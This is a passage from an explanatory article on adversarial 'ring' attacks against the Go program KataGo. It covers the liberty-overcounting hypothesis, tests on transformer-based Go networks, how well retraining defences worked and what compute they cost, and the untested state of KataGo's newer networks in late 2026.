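In an open chain, the sum stops at both ends and gives the right answer once *t* is large enough. A ring has no ends, so the sum keeps counting the same liberties again. For a ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties, the total after 30 layers covers 61 stones, or three times round the ring, and comes to about 18. The network would then evaluate the ring as far from capture when it was close.

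A correct method would need to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which would use more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the harder method. Small rings, such as the stones around an eye, cause no trouble because they are common and compact.

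The best evidence for this account comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. In many of them, the error disappears if Wu breaks the ring at one point, even though the group inside remains surrounded. The error appears whether most of the liberties are inside the ring or outside it. Overcounting would also explain why KataGo sometimes fails to kill an opponent's ring, as a player noticed in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*.

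None of this shows what the network computes. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea that a network built on local steps had seen too few rings, but he was less sure of the details. Nobody had yet traced the counting inside the network.

### The transformer test

If local message-passing were the only cause, a network without it should evaluate rings correctly. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets patches of two by two points exchange information directly across the board. The program started from random weights, learned by playing itself, and came close to superhuman strength, winning two of three games against professional players.

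The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it should have won none. After 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary was also very effective against a convolutional network trained with the same settings, so the fault it found was not specific to transformers.

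The test shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones that make the error. It doesn't refute Wu's account of why convolutional networks make it, because the transformer may have learned a different faulty rule. It also doesn't refute the part of his account about scarce data, because the transformer's own games contained few rings. Wu had said before the test that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

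A much deeper transformer might also have done better. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help, because their 16-layer network still lost to the adversary on a 13×13 board, where there is less to connect. It even misjudged a ring they built by hand on an 11×11 board.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The researchers had this mixed network and a convolutional one each play 720 games against the original adversary, starting from openings taken from 24 games in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost to the attack 70% of the time and the mixed one 24%.

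Architecture evidently affects how often a network loses to the attack. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's seeded networks had also beaten the original adversary before they lost to retrained ones.

### Narrow data or poor generalisation?

Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself gains little by building or attacking large rings. KataGo improved rapidly after adding ring positions, which fits this explanation. Their transformer doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of the network, because it trained only on ordinary games, without KataGo's special starting positions, which they couldn't use.

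The networks in the study by Ju and colleagues had learned 19×19 Go from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. The convolutional network still lost most of its games from the ring positions. Large rings are rare in human games too, so this result fits a shortage of examples better than a problem specific to self-play. It is weaker evidence than a test on a superhuman program, because these networks were far smaller than KataGo's best and may have lost some of the games for other reasons.

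The nine-round defender faced thousands of rings in training and still failed when the inner group changed shape, so scarce data can't be the full explanation either. On *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer argues that rings vary enormously. A ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the position may include kos or a second ring inside the first. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly, and what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well to rings.

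As a rough illustration, ten such features with two options each give 1,024 kinds of ring. If 0.3% of a million games start from ring positions, that is 3,000 games, or about three for each kind. An adversary needs to find only one kind that the program still misjudges.

People can apply the same idea of liberties to a kind of ring they have never seen. Researchers don't yet know why the networks can't. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the cause is something in AlphaZero-style training or a weakness of deep learning in general. Testing a Go program trained by another method could help show which. They suggest PSRO, which trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones, or the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, because a program trained by either might come across rings during training and learn to handle them.

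### Did the defences partly work?

Early in the forum discussion of the attacks, a contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* asked whether new ones would ever stop appearing. In image recognition, training against one set of misleading patterns leaves a network vulnerable to slightly different ones. But each known Go attack exploited a concept people could name, such as passing or rings, so perhaps a network could learn these concepts one by one. It wouldn't need to judge every position correctly, because search could correct the remaining errors.

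The later results partly support this hope. The table shows the new adversaries' win rates against the convolutional networks with defences:

| Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, against December 2023 network | 91% | – | – |
| Ring, against December 2023 network | – | 65% | 27% |
| Larger ring, against May 2024 network | – | 75% | 56% |
| Last of the nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% |
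| Ring with bamboo joints, against the nine-round defender | 81% | 4% | – |
| Ring after early passes, against the nine-round defender | 91% | 5% | – |

More search almost stopped the last two attacks and also weakened the gift attack. By contrast, the original adversary still won most of its games against the undefended network at ten million visits. The defences therefore removed some of the most robust attacks and made it harder to find new ones that work against deep search.

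Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust, but producing the attacks is slow. Faster methods of finding attacks would help defenders, though attackers could use those methods too.

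The argument that the defences failed depends on how little compute the attackers needed. Anyone can win about half of their games against a program by training an equally strong one, which takes about as much compute as training the program itself. The successful attacks on the defended KataGo networks used between 5% and 26% of the compute needed to train those networks. The transformer is an exception. Its adversary's full training history used more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, although most of that went into the original adversary, which could be reused.

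More search is also an inefficient defense against the strongest adversaries. Tseng and colleagues had a defended program play a copy of itself that used a fixed number of visits. The program needed a larger increase in search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome its copy, even though the copy is a far better player. Even with 64 visits against a victim's 512, the weaker adversaries won between 55% and 91% of their games, so they weren't winning simply by searching more than their victims.

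Every defence failed the study's strictest standard, which compares the program with a person of ordinary skill. In this hypothetical test, an observer who knows where the program will go wrong hands those decisions to the person, without any hint about what comes next. If the person would consistently and deliberately do much better, the program isn't robust in the way people are. An amateur would capture the small group inside the ring in time to stop most of the ring attacks, and wouldn't offer the stones in the gift attack.

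Someone who analyses ordinary games with a deep search is unlikely to meet the remaining errors. But none of these defences guarantees that a program will never lose to a much weaker opponent, so they are not enough for uses that require this.

### KataGo's networks in late 2026

Apparently no one has published a test of KataGo's newer networks against newly trained ring adversaries. Tseng and colleagues tested nothing newer than the 18-block network of May 2024. Attacking the larger 28-block networks would have required adapting their software to a new version of KataGo.

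By mid-November 2026, the newest and highest-rated network in KataGo's public run was a transformer, but the project's site lists no results against adversaries. Developers and users also share results on the chat platform Discord, so someone may have posted informal tests there.

The 2024 transformer result leaves open how well the new networks would do, because that transformer had 563 GPU-days of training and no ring positions. By May 2024, KataGo's run had used more than 70 times as much computing, and its data included both rings and gifts. If the new transformers learned from such positions, they may evaluate rings much better, especially if direct connections across the board help a network generalize to rings of other shapes. No experiment has yet combined a pure transformer with training on ring positions.

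A higher rating alone is no reason to expect a program to withstand new attacks. In the 2024 study, both the transformer and the convolutional network trained alongside it became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in July 2026 aren't evidence either way, since they seem to have come from ordinary play.

Playing the existing adversaries against the new networks would be a first test that takes little compute. If the adversaries won, the weakness would clearly remain, but even if they lost, a retrained adversary might still succeed, as the one with the larger ring did against the May 2024 network. A convincing test would require training several adversaries from different starting points against the new networks, then measuring their win rates with both shallow and deep search.
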